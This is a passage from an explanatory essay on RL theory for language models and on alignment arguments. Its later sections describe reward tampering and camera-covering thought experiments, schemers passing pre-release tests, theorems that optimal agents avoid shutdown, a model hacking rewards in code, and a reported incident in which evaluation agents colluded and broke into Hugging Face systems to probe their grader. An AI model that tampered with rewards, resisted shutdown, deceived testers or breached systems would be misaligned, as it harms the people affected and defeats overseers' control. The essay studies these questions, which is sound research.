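A short SFT phase before RL did help. On some datasets, SFT on 1% of the prompts was enough for RL to reach 96% of the reward it reached after SFT on all of them. The theorem is useful for diagnosis here because developers can measure the quantity it identifies before training, and restoring that quantity largely restores learning. The models were tiny by today's standards, but the table above suggests that larger models have the same difficulty on problems they almost never solve.

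The same reasoning applies when a learned model provides the rewards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model on people's preferences and use it to score answers. They usually judge the reward model by its accuracy, meaning how often it ranks two answers correctly. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed that an accurate reward model can still make training slow. Suppose a language model is equally likely to write a good answer and a bad one. One reward model scores them 0.51 and 0.50, and another scores them 1 and 0. Both are perfectly accurate, but the second gives rewards with 10,000 times the variance. Their theorem gives a minimum training time that grows with the inverse cube root of the variance, so the minimum is about 22 times longer with the first reward model.

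They also proved that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. Training with the inaccurate model can succeed if it scores the best answer far above the rest, even if it ranks all the others in reverse order. With 1,000 possible answers, such a model would rank only 0.2% of pairs correctly.

The second result assumes a tabular policy, with a separate parameter for every complete answer, and both results assume exact gradients and very small steps. GRPO also complicates the two-answer example because it divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives scores of 0.51 and 0.50 the same advantages as scores of 1 and 0. Razin and colleagues still report that the theory's implications held in experiments with GRPO and similar methods, on models of up to 8 billion parameters. In some cases, training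 on a reward model with higher variance worked better than training on the true reward.

### How coverage limits running time

The examples so far concern methods that sample from the current model and wait for a success. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) asked whether a cleverer method could work without a good starting model. Their conclusion depends on whether one counts the answers the learner generates or the answers it has scored. Scoring may take more resources than generating if it requires a human expert or a long computation.

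They study the usual objective of reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the base model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best policy $\pi^*$ for this objective multiplies the base model's probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. The coverage coefficient is the largest factor by which the best policy raises the probability of any answer:

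$$C \;=\; \max_{x,\,y}\; \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

A small $C$ means good coverage. $C$ is roughly the number of answers that must be drawn from the base model to get a good one by chance. In the one-in-a-million problem with $\beta = 0.05$, the best policy answers correctly 99.8% of the time, and $C$ is about a million. With $\beta = 0.1$, the stronger penalty limits even the best policy to 2.2% correct answers, and $C$ is about 22,000.

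The learner can reach the model only through a sampling oracle, so computation can be counted in queries. In each query, the learner submits a prompt and receives one sampled answer with its list of features. A weak oracle samples only from the base model, while a strong oracle samples from whichever policy in the class the learner chooses.

Coverage is unnecessary for limiting the number of scores. If the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ features, a learner can work out the weights from a number of well-chosen scores that depends on $d$ and not on $C$. An earlier algorithm, XPO, achieves this. But even when the learner knows what features a good answer has, it still has to find a text with those features.

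Foster and colleagues prove that this search can be unavoidably slow. In their hardest problem, any algorithm either has at least an eighth of all possible answers scored or needs a number of samples of at least the order of

$$\min\big\{\,e^{\beta^2 d/2},\; e^{1/(2\beta)},\; C\,\big\}$$

The problem has one prompt and one hidden good answer. The learner can search the possible parameters until it finds a policy that favours the answer, which takes time exponential in $d$, or it can draw about $C$ answers from the base model. The other terms in the minimum can make the bound much smaller than $C$. For example, with $\beta = 0.05$ and 8,000 features, the bound is about 22,000 samples, up to a constant factor, even if $C$ is a million.

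They also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that needs few scores and runs in time polynomial in $C$. It first draws many answers from the base model and requests scores only for those whose features differ enough from the ones already collected. It then fits a reward model and draws further answers by rejection sampling: it generates candidates from the base model and keeps each with a probability that rises with its estimated reward. The final policy also uses rejection sampling, so each answer it gives takes on the order of $C$ samples from the base model. No algorithm that only changes the training objective and then samples normally can match both guarantees.

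Exploring step by step can take far fewer attempts than sampling complete answers. Suppose a good answer consists of 20 steps, and the base model gets each one right half the time. It would write the complete answer about once in a million attempts, but would need only about two attempts to get each step right. Foster and colleagues prove a speed-up of this kind under an extra assumption about which policies the model can represent.

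All of these theorems assume linear-softmax policies, in which the features are fixed and training changes only their weights, as in a language model with every layer frozen except the last. Foster and colleagues cite some evidence that fine-tuning large models stays close to this regime, but the assumption rules out learning new features, as the analysis of PPO with very wide networks did. The lower bound also leaves out practice on easier problems, because its hard problem has only one prompt. In a real training set, success on easier problems may make a solution to a harder one more likely, so coverage can improve during training.

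### Exploring with the model's own representations

Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, turned the idea of seeking out unfamiliar features into a practical method. They describe each answer by a list of numbers $h$, the average of the model's last-layer activations over the answer's tokens, compressed to 512 dimensions. An answer's novelty bonus is

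$$h^\top \Sigma^{-1} h, \qquad \Sigma = \lambda I + \sum_j h_j h_j^\top$$

where the sum runs over the answers already chosen. Suppose there are two features, $\lambda = 1$, and the learner has chosen ten answers with features $(1,0)$. Another answer of that kind gets a bonus of 1/11, while an answer with features $(0,1)$ gets 1. In linear models, the bonus bounds the error of a reward prediction for the new answer.

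In one experiment, the model generated a large pool of answers and the method selected which ones to send to a verifier, a program that checks answers. With Qwen-2.5-14b-Instruct, this improved verifier efficiency by more than 50% on four of the benchmarks, compared with selecting answers at random. Tuyls and colleagues note that the method doesn't save computation, since the model must still generate the whole pool. That matches the theory, in which deliberate exploration reduces how many answers need scoring but can't avoid the computation needed to sample them.

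They also added the bonus to GRPO's rewards while training Qwen-2.5-7b-Instruct. On the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition, the resulting model solved as many problems with 80 attempts at each as the model trained with GRPO alone did with 256. Across three maths benchmarks, it needed 3.2 to 13.4 times fewer attempts to match the GRPO model's results with 256. Foster and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover this method, which uses a different algorithm and trains the whole network, but their analysis inspired the choice of bonus.

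### Does training only sharpen the base model?

Researchers compare models at different numbers of attempts with pass@$k$, the probability that at least one of $k$ answers to a problem is correct, averaged over problems. Suppose training raises the success rate on one problem from 20% to 90% and lowers it on another from 2% to 0.1%. Then pass@1 rises from 11% to 45%, but pass@256 falls from 99.7% to 61%, because the base model almost always solves the second problem within 256 attempts and the trained model usually doesn't.

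Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, reported this pattern across maths, programming and visual reasoning. Trained models did better with one attempt per problem ($k=1$), but base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at $k=128$. In a separate run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 declined steadily.

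They also found that the base model assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's answers, although they checked only two problems. They concluded that RL with verifiable rewards makes existing reasoning more reliable without adding new reasoning. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, did raise performance at every $k$. The choice of RL algorithm made little difference. With PPO, GRPO and four others, pass@1 stayed more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256.

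Coverage theory fits the first half of this finding. If GRPO can reinforce only what the model samples, it should mostly improve accuracy on problems that the base model already solves sometimes. The theory doesn't explain the losses at large $k$, and a policy that fully optimized the training objective would show gains there instead. With rewards of 0 and 1, the optimal policy under a KL penalty multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{1/\beta}$ on every prompt, so pass@$k$ should rise at every $k$. Without a penalty, the optimal policy answers every prompt correctly. The losses must therefore come from training that ends short of the optimum, for example because updates for one prompt change the answers to another, or because rare correct answers never appear in the samples. In Yue and colleagues' experiment, adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much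 lower.

A new ability is also hard to define. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines a model's capability boundary as the problems it can solve at least once with unlimited attempts. A softmax gives every token some probability, so a model that samples from its full distribution would eventually write any answer of permitted length, and every solvable problem would lie within its boundary. Yue and colleagues accept this when the number of attempts, $k$, is astronomically large, and base their claim on practical values of $k$. So the dispute is about how much training changes small probabilities.

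One reply was that the training runs had been too short. In *Scaling Up RL*, NVIDIA's researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 16,000 GPU-hours on maths, code, science, puzzles and instruction following. They periodically reset the reference model in the KL penalty to a recent copy of the policy, because a fixed reference increasingly held training back. They report pass@1 gains of 14.7 percentage points in maths and 54.8 in logic puzzles. Gains at $k=1$ can't settle whether training expands what a model can solve. According to *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026), a related paper on a model called ProRL argued that prolonged training does expand it and keeps the model ahead of its base.

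*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) offers more direct evidence for expansion. Some problems that the base model had failed to solve became solvable during ordinary training. Training only on problems with no success in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on both benchmarks, while training on easier problems could lower it. These results are compatible with coverage theory, because a model that solves a problem 5% of the time still fails all eight attempts about two-thirds of the time.

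The most careful test so far casts doubt on how both sides read their graphs. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, pointed out that estimates of pass@$k$ for neighbouring values of $k$ reuse the same answers, so separate error bars can't establish that one curve crosses another. Yang counts a crossover only if the trained model is significantly ahead at one $k$ and significantly behind at a larger one. Only one of the nine public models Yang tested at customary answer lengths met this standard, and it no longer did after a correction for testing several models. Four of the nine were models that Yue and colleagues had used as evidence. The other crossovers may still be real, because with 1,000 prompts the test often had little power to detect a small loss.

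The limit on answer length also affected the comparison. The base models wrote longer answers and reached the limit more often, which counted as a failure. One trained model never scored below its base model with a limit of 8,000 tokens, but it did so by a statistically significant margin with a limit of 32,000 tokens and the same prompts.

Yang then compared four trained models with their bases on 1,060 new competition problems, allowing 32,000 tokens per answer.

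| Trained model | Lead over base at $k=1$ | Lead over base at $k=128$ | Significant crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 points | −2.0 points | Yes |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 points | −2.1 points | Yes |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | +5.3 points | +0.8 points | No |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 points | −0.1 points | No |

ProRL, the main example of prolonged training, was one of the two models that fell behind. Neither of the larger models had a significant loss, but the comparison can't show that size was the reason, because it included only two models of each size and their training recipes differed.

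Losses at large $k$ came from a small minority of problems. Training improved performance on hard problems on average, but the trained models sampled no correct solutions to 2–3% of the problems that the base model could solve. ProRL's base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, ProRL solved one of them 105 times and the other never. On the lost problems, the trained models usually repeated a single wrong answer. When given up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution to continue from, they solved fewer than half of these problems.

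*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) similarly traces the decline to problems that the base model solves only occasionally, and reports that protecting these problems during training produced most of its method's advantage. The evidence comes from one model family and two maths benchmarks.

In Yang's own training runs, four versions of GRPO fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and stayed behind up to 4,096, while SFT stayed ahead throughout. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a similar pattern with the larger Qwen3-14B: pass@1 rose by 2.1 points and pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. So there is good support for the claim that current RL training can make a model stop solving some problems it rarely solved before, but not for the stronger claim that training never makes a new problem practically solvable.

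### One bit per answer

If RL mostly adjusts the probabilities of things the model can already do, the model may not need to store much new information during training. *LoRA Without Regret*, by John Schulman (who also led the TRPO and PPO papers) and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, makes a similar argument based on how much information the training signal contains. In supervised training, every token of an example provides information, whereas a right-or-wrong reward in RL provides at most one bit about the task per answer, however long the answer is.

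If the argument is right, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's weight matrices and trains a small addition to each, should have ample capacity even at rank 1, where each addition is the product of one column and one row. A run on 10,000 problems with 16 answers each yields at most 160,000 bits, one per answer. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, which has about 16.8 million numbers, a rank-1 addition has 8,192. Rank-1 additions to 100 such matrices contain about 819,000 numbers.

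Thinking Machines Lab found that rank-1 LoRA did match full fine-tuning in RL on two maths datasets. Few theoretical arguments in this field have led to a prediction this useful and easy to check. It is useful because LoRA needs only about 67% of the computation of full fine-tuning, according to Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the results. But the useful update could be low-rank for some reason other than the limited information in the rewards. A stricter test would use rewards that carry more information per answer and check whether the necessary rank increases.

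One bit is also only an upper limit, which a right-or-wrong reward reaches when the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of one in a million, the reward carries about 0.00002 bits on average, so the model needs about 47,000 answers to get one bit. The blog post *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* describes 60 small training runs in which a learner had to memorise a number between 1 and $N$. Learners told the number needed roughly the same number of episodes whatever the size of $N$, while those told only "right" or "wrong" needed episodes in proportion to $N$. For $N = 1{,}000$, the answer contains about 10 bits, but blind guessing takes about 500 attempts on average.

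The essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) examines why RL works on language models even though each reward may come after hundreds of thousands of tokens. At least part of the answer is that the base model already covers useful strategies. Picking one of 1,000 strategies that the model already uses takes only about 10 bits of information, whereas specifying 1,000 arbitrary tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 would take about 15,600 bits. This doesn't prove that RL can only bring out existing behaviour, because many small changes can add up over a long run.

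### Curves fitted to training runs

None of these arguments tells a developer what score a run will reach with ten times the computing power. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, approached this question without convergence theory, by fitting a curve to the early part of a run and extending it. If $C$ now stands for the amount of computation, the pass rate is

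$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_0$ is the starting pass rate and $A$ is the ceiling the curve approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the amount of computation at which the run has made half its total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. The curve is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of $C$. Khatri and colleagues chose it because it fitted more stably than the power laws developers use for pretraining. They generally left the first 1,500 GPU-hours of a run out of the fit.

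The curve separates how fast a training method learns from how high its performance can go. Short comparisons confuse the two, since one method may learn faster while another reaches a higher ceiling. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), since updated to cover this work, the study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. A large mixture-of-experts model overtook an 8-billion-parameter dense model with one-sixth of the RL computation, and its progress still followed the curve.

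The ceiling is hard to estimate from early data. Suppose two runs both start at a pass rate of 20%, with $B = 1$. One has a ceiling of 60% and a $C_{\text{mid}}$ of 10,000 GPU-hours, and the other has a ceiling of 100% and a $C_{\text{mid}}$ of 20,000 GPU-hours. After 1,000 GPU-hours, their pass rates are 23.6% and 23.8%, a difference too small to distinguish from normal noise. After 100,000 GPU-hours, they are 56% and 87%.

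*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared this curve with a simpler one in which performance rises in proportion to the logarithm of computation. Both fitted the observed part of the runs with an average $R^2$ above 0.99. Both predicted maths scores reliably up to twice the computation used for the fit, but predicted coding and planning scores less reliably. The first curve levels off, but this usually appears only late in training, after more computation than most developers can afford. The logarithmic curve can't hold indefinitely, because it rises without limit and a pass rate can't exceed 100%.

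Doubling the computation is a modest extrapolation, but no convergence bound in the previous sections could have predicted a large language-model run's score even that far ahead. But developers can fit a curve only after the run has started, and a new training method needs a new fit. Khatri and colleagues also fitted their curves to pass@1, the average pass rate on held-out problems, so a run could follow such a curve exactly while its pass@256 fell.

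## Alignment arguments that assume convergence to an optimal policy

Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, have also used convergence theory to predict what a highly capable agent would try to do. Some have concluded that such an agent would tamper with its own rewards or resist being switched off.

### From maximum reward to tampering

In its simplest form, the argument runs as follows:

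1. Reinforcement learning selects behaviour according to the reward it earns.
2. Convergence theorems show that this selection ends in a policy that earns as much reward as possible.
3. A capable agent with such a policy has reward as its goal, and will pursue it in new situations too.
4. Something physical delivers the reward, such as a sensor, a program or a person at a keyboard. An agent that controls it can get more reward than one that does the intended task.
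5. A sufficiently capable agent will therefore try to seize the source of its reward, and to gain enough power that nobody can take it back.

Researchers call the seizure in the last step wireheading.

Premise 1 is close to a definition. Premise 2 is false for current systems, because the theorems don't cover large networks and PPO often missed the optimal policy even on small games. Even if premise 2 were true, premise 3 would not follow, because agents with quite different goals can make the same choices throughout training and act differently only in new situations. The argument needs replacements for premises 2 and 3.

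### An agent that tests where its reward comes from

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) relies on planning instead of convergence. It considers an idealised agent that learns about its goal from what it observes, and argues that no observation could refute the idea that the goal is the reward signal itself.

Cohen explained the argument with a thought experiment on the Hear This Idea podcast, in the episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly measures how good the world is. A camera films the box, a program reads the number from the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward. Two hypotheses then fit all of the agent's experience equally well: the "distal" hypothesis that the reward is the number on the box, and the "proximal" hypothesis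 that it is the number the camera records.

The agent can test which hypothesis is right by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If the box shows 0.6, the distal hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.6 and the proximal one predicts 1. The reward will be 1, because it is set by the number the camera sees. From then on, the plan with the highest expected reward is to control what the camera sees for as long as possible, which includes stopping people from removing the paper.

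In the interview, Cohen gives six assumptions behind this conclusion:

- The agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as a person would.
- It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
- It does not consider the distal hypothesis far more plausible than the proximal one from the start.
- Experiments that would separate the two are cheap.
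- Its possible actions are rich enough that some sequence of them would give it lasting control over its reward.
- It can beat less capable opponents, including people, in a contest that it is possible to win.

The second, third and fourth assumptions depend on each other, as a small calculation shows. Suppose the agent currently receives 0.6 per step and gives the proximal hypothesis a probability of 1%. To test it, the agent gives up at most one step's reward. If the hypothesis is right, the agent can gain an extra 0.4 in every later step. The test is worth making if $0.01 \times 0.4 \times n > 0.6$, where $n$ is the number of later steps the agent cares about, so $n$ must be more than 150. If the agent gives the hypothesis a probability of one in a billion, it has to care about more than 1.5 billion steps.

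Cohen accepts that the assumptions can fail. For a chess program, the hypothesis that reward comes from winning at chess is much simpler than the hypothesis that it comes from a computer on Earth registering the win, and the program's moves give it almost no way to test the second hypothesis. An agent that optimizes only its next few rewards gains little from experimenting. Cohen has also designed agents that deliberately break an assumption, such as one that is pessimistic about any plan unlike those it has seen a human carry out.

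One of his earlier designs also has a convergence guarantee. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) describes an agent that tries to maximize reward only within the current episode. It proves that, with probability 1, there are only finitely many episodes in which the agent earns noticeably less than a human would in its place. As with tabular Q-learning, the result puts no limit on the number of such episodes.

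The 2022 argument doesn't depend on any convergence theorem, so the failure of premise 2 doesn't refute it. It does require that training produce an agent that fits the first two assumptions. Cohen expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce one, either because developers build in such planning or because a search through many policies eventually finds it. In an article for The Decoder, the researchers concluded that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. That conclusion combines a forecast about future training methods with a conditional argument, and the mathematics of reinforcement learning supports only the conditional argument.

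### Reward as a training signal

In the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argues against premises 2 and 3. He defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. He claims that deep reinforcement learning will probably not produce agents whose main motive is reward.

Turner argues against premise 2 using value iteration. If taking a drug on the other side of the world would be extremely rewarding, value iteration passes that high value back, state by state, and the resulting optimal policy is to travel there and take it. People don't work like this, because they never try most drugs, so nothing reinforces the habit of taking them. Turner adds that an AI that tried every action would soon destroy itself, so a sensible agent won't explore that way, and won't try wireheading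 either. He concludes that the convergence theorems don't apply, "even in spirit".

He argues against premise 3 that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. The computations active at that moment concern rubbish and bins, so the update strengthens those. The robot may later learn that the button changes its future behaviour, but it still has no reason to press the button, because nothing has reinforced a wish for button presses. It even has a reason to avoid doing so, because it would collect less rubbish if it came to care about the button.

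The policy gradient formula supports part of this, because the reward only scales the update. The policy network does not need to receive the reward as an input, and a language model trained with GRPO usually is never given its score.

Turner also anticipates the objection that training selects agents with high reward. If the agent gets a reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the room, then training selects for reaching red objects as strongly as for reaching the goal. He adds that evolution selected for reproductive success but produced people who mostly care about other things.

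His point about exploration holds for the tabular theorem, which requires infinite visits. It is less convincing as a reason to expect that training won't reinforce tampering. Much current training consists of programming tasks, where editing a test file is an ordinary action that harms nobody and may raise the score. A model can discover this by chance or may have read about it during pretraining. The comparison with drugs on another continent fits a robot far from its reward button better than it fits a program working next to its tests.

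In September 2023, Turner added a note that the essay addresses model-free policy gradient methods, such as PPO and REINFORCE. A model-free agent does not plan using learned predictions of its environment. He had already acknowledged in the original text that the choice of algorithm might matter, and that training on many different tasks could reinforce thoughts about reward because the tasks have reward in common.

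### Weak selection and explicit search

Gradient ascent still favours any pattern of behaviour that scores better, whatever its origin. Suppose a coding model contains two patterns. One writes what the user asked for, and the other writes whatever will pass the tests. Both produce the same code on 98% of the training tasks. On the remaining 2%, the tests contain a mistake and only the second pattern passes them. The second pattern's average reward is 1.00, compared with 0.98 for the first, so exact gradient ascent shifts the model towards the second.

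How quickly this happens depends on the second pattern's initial probability. If we model the two patterns as the two actions of the softmax bandit described earlier, with the same step size of 0.4, a test-passing pattern that starts with a probability of 10% reaches 50% after about 830 exact gradient steps. If it starts at one in a million, it needs about 62 million steps. These numbers are only an illustration, because a real network doesn't store its motives as separate entries in a table, but they show why both sides can be partly right. The selection pressure that worries Cohen exists, but it may have very little effect within a training run of realistic length.

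Another objection is that Turner's restriction leaves out the methods most likely to produce maximisers. Many algorithms, such as DQN, act on explicit estimates of future reward. A model-based agent also predicts the results of actions it has never taken and chooses the plan with the highest predicted reward. If its model predicts that covering the camera will yield a reward of 1, it can choose to do so without ever having tried it, so a lack of exploration in training no longer prevents this behaviour. DreamerV3, for example, learns a model of its environment and trains its policy on imagined experience. Whether such an agent covers the camera depends on what its model has learned to predict reward from, which is the subject of Cohen's third assumption.

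For language models, the distinction is less clear. Developers normally discard PPO's value network after training, and GRPO never has one. The policy network may still plan internally, even though the training method is model-free. *General agents need world models* (2025) cites mounting evidence that model-free agents can learn implicit models of their environment, and even implicit planning algorithms. It also proves that an agent with limited regret across a sufficiently diverse set of simple tasks must have learned a model of its environment. But a world model is compatible with any goal, and the theorem doesn't imply that the agent uses its model to seek reward.

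Cohen's own reply to Turner is about competence. To do well at a long series of unfamiliar video games, an agent must work out what raises the score in each one, so it has to treat the score as evidence about what it should be doing. In the interview, Cohen doubts that anything could collect far more reward than a person can without trying to collect it. He also rejects the comparison with evolution, because a training algorithm with a good model of the world can test a policy on imagined cases and correct it before those cases occur. Evolution can test a heuristic only on real lives, and has not yet had time to adapt people to a world with sperm banks.

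This reply is strongest for agents that keep learning what to do after deployment. A model that has learned a fixed range of tasks can score highly with habits suited to each one. Cohen grants this for narrow tasks. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how varied future systems' tasks will be.

### Selection without convergence

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a December 2025 post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tries to keep what is sound in premise 1 without assuming premise 2. It treats an AI's behaviour as the result of many "cognitive patterns", which are computations that influence what the AI does. A pattern gains influence if it leads to behaviour that causes training to strengthen it. The AI's final patterns depend on this selection and on which patterns were likely to begin with, much as a Bayesian conclusion depends on both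 evidence and prior.

To estimate how strongly training selects for a motive, one draws a diagram of causes and effects. In the post's main example, a coding agent's reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a reward model. Higher reward gives the patterns responsible more influence, and that influence carries over into deployment. Three kinds of motive do equally well in this diagram:

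- Fitness-seekers want reward itself, or something close to it such as influence over the deployed model.
- Schemers want something that being deployed would help them achieve, such as a long-term goal that requires power, so they collect reward as a means.
- "Kludges" are mixtures of narrower drives, such as passing tests in one context and pleasing the reward model in another, which together produce the same high-scoring behaviour.

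The argument at the start of this section covers only the first kind. The post also explains why an AI's abilities can affect whether training strengthens a motive. Suppose an AI wants to raise the reward recorded in a log file. If it can only do this by passing tests, training strengthens the motive. But if it learns to edit the file directly, and the edit doesn't affect the reward used in training, making the edit doesn't strengthen the motive.

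Selection on training behaviour can't distinguish between motives that produce the same behaviour, so the post considers other factors. Kludges may be easy to learn because simple habits need little reasoning. They do worse when a new training environment rewards something that no existing habit covers, and training then favours more general motives. There are many possible schemers, because a great many long-term goals would lead to the same strategy. Pretraining also matters. According to the post, many current models finish training without adopting exploits that would have raised their reward, because they never tried them.

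Developers also select among models when they test them before release. They could, for example, credibly offer a model a high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker should accept, even though developers will then try to remove this tendency. An AI that wants influence after deployment should refuse, as should a competent schemer, so repeated testing could remove reward-seekers and leave schemers.

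This framework covers trained networks without requiring them to be optimal, which none of the convergence theorems can do. But it is less precise. It doesn't supply probabilities, and people with different priors could reach different conclusions from the same diagram. The post acknowledges that the framework will help little if each update depends heavily on the ones before it. For example, an early penalty might stop a model from ever trying a subtler version of the same exploit. A May 2026 follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that the most important omission is the effect of an AI's own reflection on its motives.

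### A theorem about power and its weaker successors

The last step of the original argument is about power. Three results, published over about four years, show what happens to a theorem as researchers bring its assumptions closer to trained systems.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, began with optimal policies. They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

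$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

$V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the optimal value of state $s$ when the reward function is $R$, and the average runs over a range of reward functions. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for the starting state, which the agent can't influence.

Suppose a robot stands at a fork. Turning left shuts it down for good. Turning right takes it to room A, where it can stay forever or move on to room B and stay there. If the reward for each state is an independent random number between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average value of one reward. Room A has a power of 2/3, the average value of the larger of two rewards, because the robot can choose between the rooms.

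A counting argument then shows that optimal robots tend to avoid shutdown. Assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to shutdown, room A and room B in each of the six possible orders. A robot that maximises its long-run average reward ends up wherever the reward is 3, which is shutdown in two of the orders and one of the rooms in the other four. With 1,000 rooms, shutdown would be best in only about 0.1% of the orders. Turner and colleagues prove a general version for any starting assignment of rewards, and apply it to Pac-Man, where dying immediately rules out thousands of other endings. The tendency depends on a long horizon. If the robot maximised only its next reward, shutdown and room A would each be the better choice in three of the six orders.

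The theorem doesn't cover training, so it applies to a trained agent only if training yields an optimal policy. Turner and colleagues note that superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal in complex environments, and that in most real tasks the agent can't observe the full state. They expected their main conclusions to generalise anyway, but did not prove it. The expectation is plausible for shutdown avoidance, since a Pac-Man player can be far from optimal and still avoid the ghosts.

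"Most" is also a count of reward functions, with every reordering given equal weight. Developers don't choose rewards at random, and could choose one that makes it worthwhile for the agent to shut down when asked. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this but warn that such rewards may be hard to specify. The theorem also doesn't imply that an optimal agent takes the more powerful option at every step. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives an example in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, but the first action has only a 1/3 probability of being optimal.

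*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the requirement of optimality. It considers any procedure whose choice depends on a parameter, such as a reward function. The procedure is retargetable if changing the parameter can redirect it from one outcome to others. The paper's simplest example takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses A if the number is 1 and B otherwise. This procedure doesn't maximise anything, but it chooses B for five of the six parameter settings. A "stubborn" procedure, which chooses A for every number, is not retargetable. When one set of outcomes is larger than another, retargetable procedures choose from the larger set for most parameter settings, and staying alive usually leaves more outcomes open than dying.

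To use this result, one has to show that a real training process is retargetable. The thesis applies the idea to learned policies in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. Coverage theory gives a reason for caution about assuming retargetability in language models, because if the base model almost never produces a behaviour, changing the reward to favour it may barely change the trained model. To that extent, the training process resembles the stubborn procedure, and pretraining determines more of the outcome than the reward does.

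Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár's *Power-Seeking Can Be Probable and Predictive for Trained Agents* (2023) explicitly accounts for training. It assumes that the agent has learned one of the goals consistent with the rewards it received in training. Many of these goals differ only in situations that never arose in training. The paper proves, under simplifying assumptions, that an agent in a new situation where it can either shut down or avoid shutdown will probably avoid it. This result requires the network to have a goal and to act on it in unfamiliar circumstances, which is close to premise 3, but no longer requires training to find an optimal policy for the developers' reward.

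| Result | Main assumption about the agent | What remains to be shown |
|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | Its policy is optimal in a finite MDP | That training gets close enough to optimal, and that the actual reward is a typical one |
| Turner and Tadepalli | Changing a parameter can redirect its choices | That the training process has this property |
| Krakovna and Kramár | It has learned a goal that fits its training rewards | That the network has a goal and acts on it in new situations |

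Each new theorem covers more kinds of agent but leaves more for experiments to establish. The 2019 paper's conclusion rests mostly on the mathematics of MDPs. By 2023, the conclusion depends mainly on an assumption about how neural networks generalise, which no convergence theorem addresses.

### Behaviour directed at graders

Evidence from trained models bears on premise 3, though much of it doesn't distinguish between possible motives. In the largest incident, in July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their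 main motive seemed to be to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

These agents devoted a lot of effort to their grader, which is unexpected on Turner's account of an agent absorbed in its task. But an agent may study a grader because it wants a high score for its own sake, because it takes the score as the definition of its task, or because a high score serves some further aim. The incident is therefore consistent with fitness-seekers, kludges and schemers, in the behavioral selection model's terms. It was also a single incident without a comparison group, so it doesn't show how common the behaviour is or whether reinforcement learning caused it.

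Other evidence favours mixtures of motives. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes an Anthropic model that researchers trained to study reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in a reward. The model sought such exploits when it wrote code but behaved as intended in ordinary conversation. A model whose only goal was reward should seek it in both settings, unless it was hiding that goal in one of them.

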